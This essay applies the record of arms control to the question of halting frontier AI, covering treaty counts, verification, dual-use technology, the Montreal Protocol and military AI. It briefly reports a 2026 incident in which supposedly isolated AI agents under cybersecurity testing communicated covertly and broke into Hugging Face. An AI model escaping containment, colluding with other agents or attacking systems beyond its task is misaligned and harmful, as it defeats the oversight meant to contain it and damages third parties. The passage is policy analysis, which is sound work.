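Only six of Scharre and Lamberth's 44 attempts count as outright failures, which is surprisingly few given how rare arms control is. The list omits the Baruch Plan and the 1899 proposals to ban automatic rifles and warships with rams. An attempt generally had to produce an agreed text to be included. The list therefore underrepresents cases in which a proposal to give up a valuable weapon failed in committee, and it leaves out weapons that nobody proposed to restrict.

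The cases missing from the record skew it in both directions. No conference has seriously tried to abolish the ordinary rifle, and including it would support the claim that states keep the weapons they value. Navies stopped building rams without any treaty, so including the ram would weaken the link between low military value and formal bans.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, avoid part of the problem by starting from weapons instead of treaties, but they still had to decide which weapons to include. They left out bayonets and other edged weapons, reasoning that these had little effect on modern military power and that states had few reasons to control them. Scharre and Lamberth, however, count one kind of bayonet as a success for arms control. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed model after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing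 soldiers caught with it. With only a few dozen cases, choices like this can change the result.

Tacit restraint is harder still to count. Scharre and Lamberth list only three examples (the saw-backed bayonet, the neutron bomb and anti-satellite weapons), all successes. When tacit restraint fails, there is usually no broken promise to record, so the failure goes uncounted. It can also be hard to tell restraint from lack of interest or from the effect of other pressures. The United States dropped its plan to put neutron bombs in Europe in the late 1970s after a public outcry, which is different from holding back because the Soviet Union did.

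Anti-satellite weapons are harder to reconcile with the claim that military value is an obstacle to restraint. Both superpowers showed that they could attack satellites, which their armed forces increasingly relied on, yet both canceled their programs in the 1980s. Three examples are too few to show whether unwritten restraint often covers valuable weapons, but if it does, counting only treaties will make military value look like more of an obstacle than it is.

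Hindsight affects how analysts rate the weapons they do count. Scharre and Lamberth write that blinding lasers would undoubtedly have military value. The Pentagon said its rifle laser had little military value, but only after canceling it. If an analyst accepts the Pentagon's judgment over Scharre and Lamberth's, the case supports the claim; otherwise it is a counterexample.

A ban also stops the work that would have shown what a weapon could do. The United States ended its biological weapons trials before it knew how reliably a real attack would sicken people. A 1977 convention prohibits the use of weather modification and other large-scale environmental changes as weapons, and armed forces have not developed such weapons since. Scharre and Lamberth think some would have been useful, but nobody can check. Weapons that escape a ban keep improving, as aircraft did after 1907. The gap in value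 between banned and permitted weapons therefore tends to widen after a ban, partly because of it.

Finally, states may sign agreements that require only what they already meant to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states keep them because most treaties require little of them. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

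By that standard, some of the best-kept agreements achieved very little. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor, which neither superpower seriously planned to do, and does not cover missile submarines. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success, along with the treaties banning weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, but they acknowledge that such bans have worked only where deploying weapons had little military value. The INF Treaty achieved much more, eliminating 2,692 missiles, but a list that counts each treaty once gives it the same weight as the Seabed Treaty.

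### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 kinds of weapon, 50 of high military value and 50 of low. States try to ban 10 of the high-value kinds and 40 of the low-value kinds, and half of the attempts in each group succeed.

| | High-value weapons | Low-value weapons |
|---|---|---|
| All weapons | 50 | 50 |
| Attempted bans | 10 | 40 |
| Successful bans | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate of attempts | 50% | 50% |
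| Share of all weapons banned | 10% | 40% |

Low-value weapons account for 20 of the 25 successful bans and 20 of the 25 failed ones. Among the bans states attempted, a weapon's military value therefore made no difference to whether a ban succeeded. The successes alone appear to support the military-value claim, because 80 percent of them fit it.

Military value still affected which weapons states tried to ban. They tried to ban 80 percent of the low-value weapons and 20 percent of the valuable ones, and they gave up low-value weapons four times as often. In this example, then, the military-value claim is true in the sense that states mostly give up weapons they value little, but talks on valuable weapons are no less likely to succeed than other talks.

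It would be just as wrong to promise that half of all future attempts to ban valuable weapons will succeed. Governments presumably chose those 10 because the prospects looked good. The weapons may have been easy to count, or the rivals may have been on better terms. If bans on the other 40 had no chance, the success rate across all 50 valuable weapons would be 10 percent.

Rating a weapon's value after the outcome of talks is known can make value appear to affect that outcome when it does not. Suppose an analyst wrongly rates two of the five valuable weapons that states banned as low-value, because states gave them up. The success rate for valuable weapons falls from five in ten to three in eight, or about 38 percent, and the rate for the others rises from 20 in 40 to 22 in 42, or about 52 percent.

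### Were the successes simply easier to monitor?

Even if the pattern is real, something other than military value might explain it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal depends on whether cheating can be detected without exposing military secrets. They tested the model on three rivalries: the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

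The interwar years provide the best comparison, because the same governments discussed several weapons at about the same time. They capped battleships, the weapon that navies prized most, but failed to limit aircraft, whose value was still unproven. If military value were all that mattered, the reverse should have happened. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary", since the facts always came out. But factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly from trained reserves.

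Inspectors might have closed that gap. Allied teams had supervised Germany's disarmament in the 1920s, and both Britain and France believed the supervision worked. The two governments may have been too confident. Vaynman and Volpe cite a historian's finding that the inspectors, faced with some 7,000 factories, struggled to tell military machinery from civilian. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery while claiming to do railway work.

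France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain refused them. The British cabinet's papers show that ministers feared inspections would reveal how low their stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it. Because these discussions were private, they are better evidence of Britain's motives than the reasons diplomats give in public.

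By 1996 Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, and American leaders took this as a sign of hidden weapons. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the office that ran his personal security, and captured recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. If a state may refuse inspection to protect other secrets, its refusal is weak evidence of how much it values the weapon.

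The Cold War evidence is less clear. Coe and Vaynman contrast a missile freeze proposed in 1964, which failed, with the similar SALT I agreement of 1972, and they credit SALT I's success to better satellites. But in 1964 the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, so a freeze would have locked in its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers. The more equal balance could explain the success of SALT I as well as better satellites do.

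Their comparison of the two rounds of INF talks has a similar problem. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second, the negotiators found a way to check missiles leaving a factory without exposing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. These changes made a deal easier, but Gorbachev had also come to power and wanted one.

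Monitoring thus helps explain which valuable weapons states have limited. Value is still part of the explanation, because even in Coe and Vaynman's model the temptation to cheat depends on what a weapon is worth. In most of their successful cases, states also limited their weapons without renouncing them: the navies kept their battleships and the superpowers kept their long-range missiles.

### How many states had to agree

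Scharre and Lamberth argue that control is easier when only a few states need to agree. During the Cold War, two states could settle most questions about missiles, and several of their agreements later broke down as other countries became more important. Scharre and Lamberth cite the ABM and INF treaties and the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which Russia suspended in 2007.

Verification also seems stronger when two states negotiate. Miars and colleagues scored it from 0 to 100, mainly on how many ways the parties can inspect, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically.

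| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

High-risk treaties scored about 14 points higher on average than low-risk ones, but treaties among many states had weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same database and found that in agreements between two states, the parties themselves carry out 58 of the 61 kinds of check. In wider agreements the parties carry out only about half, and international bodies do the rest.

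The three highest scores all belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they are closer to one case counted three times than to three independent cases. The Iran deal, which had the next highest score, involved seven countries and the European Union. Control is also possible with many parties. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many people had expected 25 to 30 within a few decades.

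The number of states and a weapon's value are also hard to separate. China's missiles made a treaty between two states inadequate by making intermediate-range missiles more valuable to the United States.

### Norms and the nuclear taboo

States may also restrain weapons because they have come to regard them as illegitimate. Expanding bullets give this some support. Police forces use them regularly while armies mostly do not, and Scharre and Lamberth trace the difference to the 1899 ban and the earlier ban on exploding bullets. Low value cannot be the whole reason armies avoid them, though most armies in 1899 were satisfied with ordinary bullets.

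The best-known argument for norms concerns nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why the superpowers spared each other, but not why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or, in 1991, Iraq, neither of which had any. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald used official records to argue that American leaders gradually came to see nuclear use as unacceptable. Some resented the taboo. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in 1953 that the government should try to remove it, which is fairly good evidence that he felt constrained by it.

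But nuclear weapons often had limited military value in these wars. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that using them in Vietnam would give the United States no decisive advantage, and might harm it if the other side obtained them too. A president who held back for that reason would be hard to distinguish from one who held back because of a taboo.

Survey experiments can separate the two, at least for the public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy it, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which a nuclear strike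 on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American troops. More than half of respondents preferred the strike.

These results suggest that public aversion to nuclear weapons is weak when the weapons seem useful. They are less damaging to Tannenwald's account of officials, because survey respondents considering an imaginary war do not have to face allies, advisers or the consequences, as a president would. In any case, the dispute is about the use of nuclear weapons. Even if a taboo has prevented their use, it has not led the states that rely on them to give them up.

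### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a list of weapons that includes those nobody tried to restrict. Vaynman and Volpe's two dozen kinds of weapon would be a reasonable starting point. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes another candidate, a dataset that tracks when each state adopted 31 technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles.

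Researchers would then have to rate each weapon's value from evidence that predates the talks, without knowing how the talks ended. The adoption data could help, but a count of adopters would be misleading. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a count would rank them far below the rifle. Researchers also couldn't use a count to rate a weapon that states banned before any of them adopted it.

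The test would also have to separate the decision to seek a ban from the success of the attempt. The dataset used in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* would help because it covers agreements proposed since 1945 as well as those that states signed. Researchers would have to define success as a change in behavior, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend, and estimate what each state would otherwise have done. They would also need to account for monitoring and the number of states at the same time.

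There may be too few cases to tell whether the pattern is a law or an effect of which cases are counted. In the worked example, five of ten attempts on valuable weapons succeeded. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Real attempts provide less information than their number suggests, because the same few governments made many of them.

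The best alternative is probably to compare the same weapon at different times, as with Finland's changing view of mines. This avoids some of the problems of choosing which weapons to count, but it introduces another bias, because a state that leaves a treaty attracts more attention than one that stays, as Norway has in the mine ban. Researchers would need to find out how often states kept a restriction even after the weapon became more valuable.

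## Civilian economic value as a second obstacle

A government that gives up landmines loses a weapon. If it gave up aircraft, uranium or chemicals, it would also lose industries that employ people and pay taxes. Negotiators can avoid that loss by banning only the military uses. But a government can then cheat by hiding a weapons program inside a legal industry, and inspectors looking for it may learn trade secrets.

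Coe and Vaynman's model illustrates how much the civilian income lost to a wider ban could matter. In the example with slow arming and satellites that catch four attempts in five, a deal that gives the two states a joint gain of 1 survives as long as G, the gain from arming successfully, is below about 8.8. If the ban costs them 0.5 in civilian income, the joint gain falls to 0.5 and the limit on G falls to about 4.7. If it costs them more than 1, they have no reason to make a deal. A state that cheated would also keep earning the civilian income, which makes cheating more tempting.

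### Two measures of dual use

Every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why talks fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the outcome depends on two features of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons and civilian goods are made on the same production lines, how the state deploys them, and how quickly it could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, rivals need more monitoring to detect cheating.

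Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it depends on the technology's range of uses and cost per unit. When integration is high, inspectors see more that is unrelated to the treaty. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may learn how the country makes all its other drones.

Low distinguishability and high integration together create what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to allow. They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 episodes.

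| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements on both. | 16 episodes, including warships and artillery. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements on three. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

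The most useful evidence comes from technologies that moved from one cell to another. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Better satellites and changes in the rockets probably both contributed to the success of SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, while the American intelligence estimate of 1971 emphasized how the rockets had changed.

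In space, by contrast, weapons became harder to tell apart from civilian craft. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors, because American officials were confident that they could recognize an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking that any ban on anti-satellite weapons cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too many American secrets. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union nevertheless declared a moratorium on its anti-satellite tests in 1983, and the United States canceled its air-launched anti-satellite missile in 1988, so tacit restraint may still be possible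 when countries cannot agree on a treaty.

The scores call for some caution because Vaynman and Volpe assigned them knowing how each case had ended, and five episodes are a small basis for defining a dead zone. Their theory also concerns detection and secrets, so it does not measure the income a ban would destroy.

### Bombers and airliners at Geneva

On July 23, 1932, delegates to the disarmament conference in Geneva resolved to abolish all bombing from the air if they could agree on how to make the ban effective. According to De Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), governments would have to limit the number and design of military aircraft, regulate civil aircraft, and place civil aircraft that exceeded certain limits under an international regime. That November, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned Parliament that the bomber would always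 get through. He also spoke favorably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, though *World police for world peace* (2009) describes him as not very hopeful.

Disarmament proposals covered civil aviation because a country that scrapped its bombers but kept a large airline would still have a reserve air force. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) stated that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. France therefore wanted international bodies to own every transport aircraft above a weight limit, though it left the figure blank. International companies would fly the routes, member states would share the orders for new aircraft, and the League could requisition the whole fleet.

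Industry disliked the idea. A federation quoted in the Hokitika Guardian (1932), a New Zealand newspaper, expected design to suffer and leadership in aviation to pass to countries outside the scheme. Governments outside Europe objected too. In February 1933 Anthony Eden presented a British plan to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation. According to *Regulation of Aviation*, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable. In April the United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina declared that international control outside Europe faced "insuperable difficulties".

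*The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a historian's account of these plans, adds that British campaigners used the ease of converting airliners to argue for League control of all aviation, which many of them wanted for its own sake. Others could use it as an excuse to do nothing. The foreign secretary, John Simon, told Parliament in July 1934 that he knew of no government that had explicitly opposed abolishing military aviation, but that abolition was "not practicable" without measures against the misuse of civil aircraft (Hansard, 1934). A government could therefore support abolition in public with little risk of having to carry it out.

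The plan faced other obstacles besides civil aviation. *To Abolish Bombing* describes the uproar in May 1933 over Britain's wish to keep bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Germany walked out of the conference that October, which would probably have ended the plan anyway.

Vaynman and Volpe score military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft from 1903 onward, because fighters have no civilian counterpart and military designs increasingly diverged from civilian ones. That score looks wrong for large bombers in 1932. Four years later, the Junkers Ju 52, a German airliner, was dropping bombs in the Spanish Civil War. Their case study of aircraft also omits the Geneva talks. If they had scored the bombers of 1932 separately, as hard to distinguish, the failure of those talks would have fallen in the dead zone and supported their theory.

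### The bargain over nuclear energy

Civilian nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful programs would be closest to a bomb. Governments agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that same year.

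The treaty let members keep the industry. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them equipment and know-how, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA still helps its members with peaceful uses, and that the chemical weapons inspectorate gives similar help with chemistry. Members received civilian benefits for accepting inspection, whereas the French plan for aviation would have taken states' airliners away.

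Inspection was tolerable because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the records that these officials feared exposing military secrets outside the nuclear program. The officials even saw an advantage in inspection, since it could assure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and give the Soviets less reason to attack.

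Peaceful nuclear programs also bring states closer to a weapon. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not IAEA inspectors, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. The inspectors then found that the country had broken its obligations. Even so, far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1960s.

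### Why chemical firms helped and biotechnology firms refused

The chemical industry is far larger than the nuclear one. It makes products worth $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year, and many of its plants could switch quickly to making poison gas. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology as having military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, with few uses as a weapon and very many in the civilian economy. They give biotechnology since 1953 the same scores. Yet international inspectors visit chemical plants and have no right to visit biotechnology laboratories.

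They attribute the difference to what the companies had to hide. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business with few secrets that competitors could use, and companies were used to government inspectors at their plants. The companies helped diplomats write procedures to protect the secrets they had. Under the resulting Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can lock data in a safe and cover sensitive equipment before inspectors see it. Companies also stood to lose business if their governments didn't join, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. American manufacturers warned in 1997 that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports.

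Diplomats had been working since 1995 on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections because they were competing to develop new drugs and their unpublished research was often their main asset. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not improve the ability to verify compliance.

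Commercial secrecy was therefore only part of the American case. That September, the New York Times revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts and had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, both for defensive research. Inspectors might have asked awkward questions about such projects. It is hard to say whether the United States would have accepted the protocol if its drug companies had been satisfied with it.

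The comparison also shows that the two scores alone could not have predicted the different outcomes. The scores are identical for chemicals and biotechnology, and Vaynman and Volpe could distinguish the cases only by studying which interests had prevailed in each debate.

### The Montreal Protocol and substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had little military importance, so their history shows how civilian value alone affects a restraint agreement. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

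DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it changed its position and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Most substitutes were not yet on sale in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Where substitutes took longer, as with asthma inhalers, governments allowed exemptions.

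Other features made the agreement easier than arms control. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of some $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. By its figures, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone, so it had little reason to cheat. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement. A state that disarms alone usually makes itself less safe, so the protocol is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. It does show that governments will ban a profitable product when users can switch to something else and its makers can sell the replacement.

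### AI's economic weight

Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of their dataset because it is not itself a weapon, but they expect it to end up in the dead zone. They think the differences between military and civilian AI systems will lie in code that outsiders cannot see. Inspectors who could read the code might learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Scharre and Lamberth found that such rules have also held up worse in war than complete bans.

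In early 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The total is roughly $500 billion. Some of that is unrelated to AI, but data centers for AI account for much of it. Revenue from selling AI models was much smaller. OpenAI reported that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026. AI also earns money in other ways, such as by improving advertising, but investors were paying mostly for what they expected future models to do, and a halt would threaten those expectations.

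*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, concludes that AI is harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons because commercial and military competition both drive its development, and either would keep it advancing even if governments or companies managed to restrain the other. The paper compares AI with these weapons on eight dimensions, including verification, substitutes and the number of actors who could enter the field, and finds AI harder to control on all of them.

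The argument about reinforcing pressures is convincing, but the comparison makes the earlier cases look easier than they were. Dasdan treats chemical and biological weapons as purely military matters, but the fate of both inspection systems depended partly on civilian industry. Dasdan also treats nuclear power as separable from weapons, although American officials in the 1950s and 1960s feared that it was not. Finally, Dasdan calls AI development unobservable because it takes place in software, but that software runs in data centers, the largest of which are hard to hide.

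### Could inspectors recognize a superintelligence project?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that controls on AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but argues that a project to build superintelligence is different. Such a project would need the largest data centers and specialized chips, which would set it apart from most civilian AI work, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. States could reduce the risk to their secrets by keeping the computers that train such a system separate from those that run military AI. The paper's broader argument is that rivals would be safer if none of them raced to build superintelligence.

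Vaynman and Volpe ask whether inspectors can tell if a system is military or civilian, which may be impossible from outside. Katzke and Futerman ask instead whether a project is trying to build superintelligence. If a treaty banned that for everyone, inspectors would not need to know whether the project was military or civilian. The Montreal Protocol avoided the same difficulty by limiting CFCs regardless of their use. However, a ban this wide also gives up the civilian benefits.

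It is less clear that inspectors could recognize such a project. Companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in large data centers for ordinary commercial reasons. A project to build superintelligence might look like, or even be, the development of the next commercial model. It would not be cut off from the economy if the same company, staff and computers also served millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman's claim applies better to a separate government project than to a company that improves its products step by step. To cover such a company, a treaty would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training.

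Such a line would leave existing models on the market, and developers could still build specialized systems below the cap. Dasdan's claim that AI has no substitutes is therefore too strong for a halt of this kind. But these substitutes are poorer than the ones DuPont could offer. If the next model would have been much more useful, customers would not regard the current one as a full replacement, and its developer would have nothing new to sell.

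A cap on computing power may also become less reliable over time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they needed. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading reasoning models in early 2025 with much more efficient training, as evidence that better algorithms were already weakening fixed limits.

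## What the record predicts for halting AI that armed forces prize

Armed forces, as well as companies, would lose something if frontier AI were halted. Events in 2026 show that armed forces value AI highly, but much of the evidence concerns systems they already have, which a halt would probably leave in service.

### What armed forces do with AI

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software that uses AI to help find targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react.

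Faster targeting did not win the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

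AI may therefore be worth less in war than its buyers think. But treaties depend on what governments believe a weapon is worth, and the Pentagon is still expanding its use of AI. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots in every service. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to start operating. The command needs new legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

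The Pentagon has also refused to let a supplier restrict how it uses AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that judges upheld the designation two to one on September 25, although another court had found a parallel designation unlawful in August. The dispute is strong evidence that the Pentagon values freedom of use, but weaker evidence of how much it values any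 one model, since it could buy from Anthropic's competitors.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and that AI is central to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to build AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command and control. These descriptions are good evidence of Chinese ambitions, but they do not show what Chinese units have in service.

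Governments seldom describe their cyber operations, so the best public evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 took part in the attack. An armed force that could direct such agents would have a powerful weapon. Weaker states can also try to use commercial models for military purposes. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic found an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

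A halt would let armed forces keep Maven and cheap drones. They would lose the improvements they expect from later models, and nobody has measured what those improvements are worth. The Pentagon's conduct suggests it expects a great deal from them, but military technology has often surprised the experts.

### Which past weapons AI resembles

Frontier AI is not one weapon, and its capabilities resemble different cases in the record.

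| Capability | Who stands to gain most | Nearest past case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making pathogens | Weak states and terrorists | Biological weapons in 1969 | Terrorists can use another country's models |
| Cyber attack | Whoever has the best models | The atomic bomb in 1946 | Defenders can use AI to repair flaws |
| Automated AI research | Whoever automates it first | The atomic bomb in 1946 | The lead may grow instead of shrinking |
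| AI that its makers cannot control | Nobody | Fallout from nuclear tests | Nobody has measured the danger |

A government with nuclear weapons has little use for a new disease, as American officials concluded in 1969, and good reason to keep other people from making one. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood 2026) mentions evidence of attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research, so the danger is no longer hypothetical. Great powers could require developers to stop their models from helping with such research without giving up much. Nixon could renounce biological weapons alone, but a country that blocks this help in its own models needs other countries to do the same, because it is still exposed to people who use foreign models. The comparison with 1969 would also weaken if AI made a pathogen's effects easier to predict and confine, because unpredictability was a main reason the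 United States thought the weapons useless.

AI for cyber attack looks more like the atomic bomb when only one country had it, because the leader has an advantage to protect and the follower wants to catch up. But cyber attacks are easier to defend against than an atomic bomb, since software companies can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. If attackers and defenders had equally good models, much of the advantage might cancel out. Repairs take time, though, so whoever first had a much better model could do a lot of damage before others caught up.

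Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show what harm an AI system might do. Methods for examining a model's internals are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

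Automated AI research has no close precedent, because no earlier weapon helped design its successor. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but a country whose AI speeds up its own research might pull further ahead of its rivals, or it might run short of computer chips and gain little. Faster research would also make any agreement more fragile, because in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal is weaker when a cheater can arm quickly.

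A system that its makers could not control might harm every country, including the one that built it. Radioactive fallout also crossed borders, and it helped bring about the 1963 test ban. But scientists could measure fallout, while estimates of the chance of losing control of AI rest on theory, expert surveys and smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A closer parallel may be the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Everyone would have borne that risk, but it was judged by a few Manhattan Project physicists working in secret for one side. They calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the government went ahead with the test.

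The greatest difficulty with all these comparisons is that one general-purpose model may have every capability in the table. Governments could ban biological weapons and keep their missiles, but they cannot stop the training of a model because it could help make biological weapons and still let the same model get better at cyber attack. They can only require its developer to remove or block the help with biological weapons.

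### The argument that racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument, along with a second assumption that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

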